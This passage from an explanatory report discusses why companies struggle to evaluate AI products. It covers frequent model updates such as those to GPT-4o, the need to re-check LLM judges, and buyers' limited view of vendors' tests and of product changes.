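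The product may also change before a long test has finished. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Each new model may make different mistakes, so a company has to check its judge again and may have to reconsider its criteria. Anthropic said in an advertisement for a training session, *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), that most teams releasing agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Anthropic was promoting a session on it. But a team without its own tests would find it hard to know whether a new model was better.

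Buyers have less evidence about a product's quality than its maker does. They can run their own cases during a trial period, but they rarely see the vendor's A/B tests, its records of failures or its reasons for changing the product. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that they could not see what outside suppliers' applications did with their data. Vendors have reasons to keep results private, including trade secrets, legal risk and promises to other customers. They also may not tell buyers when a product changes. OpenAI didn't announce its GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so a company whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend would have had to discover the change from the replies.
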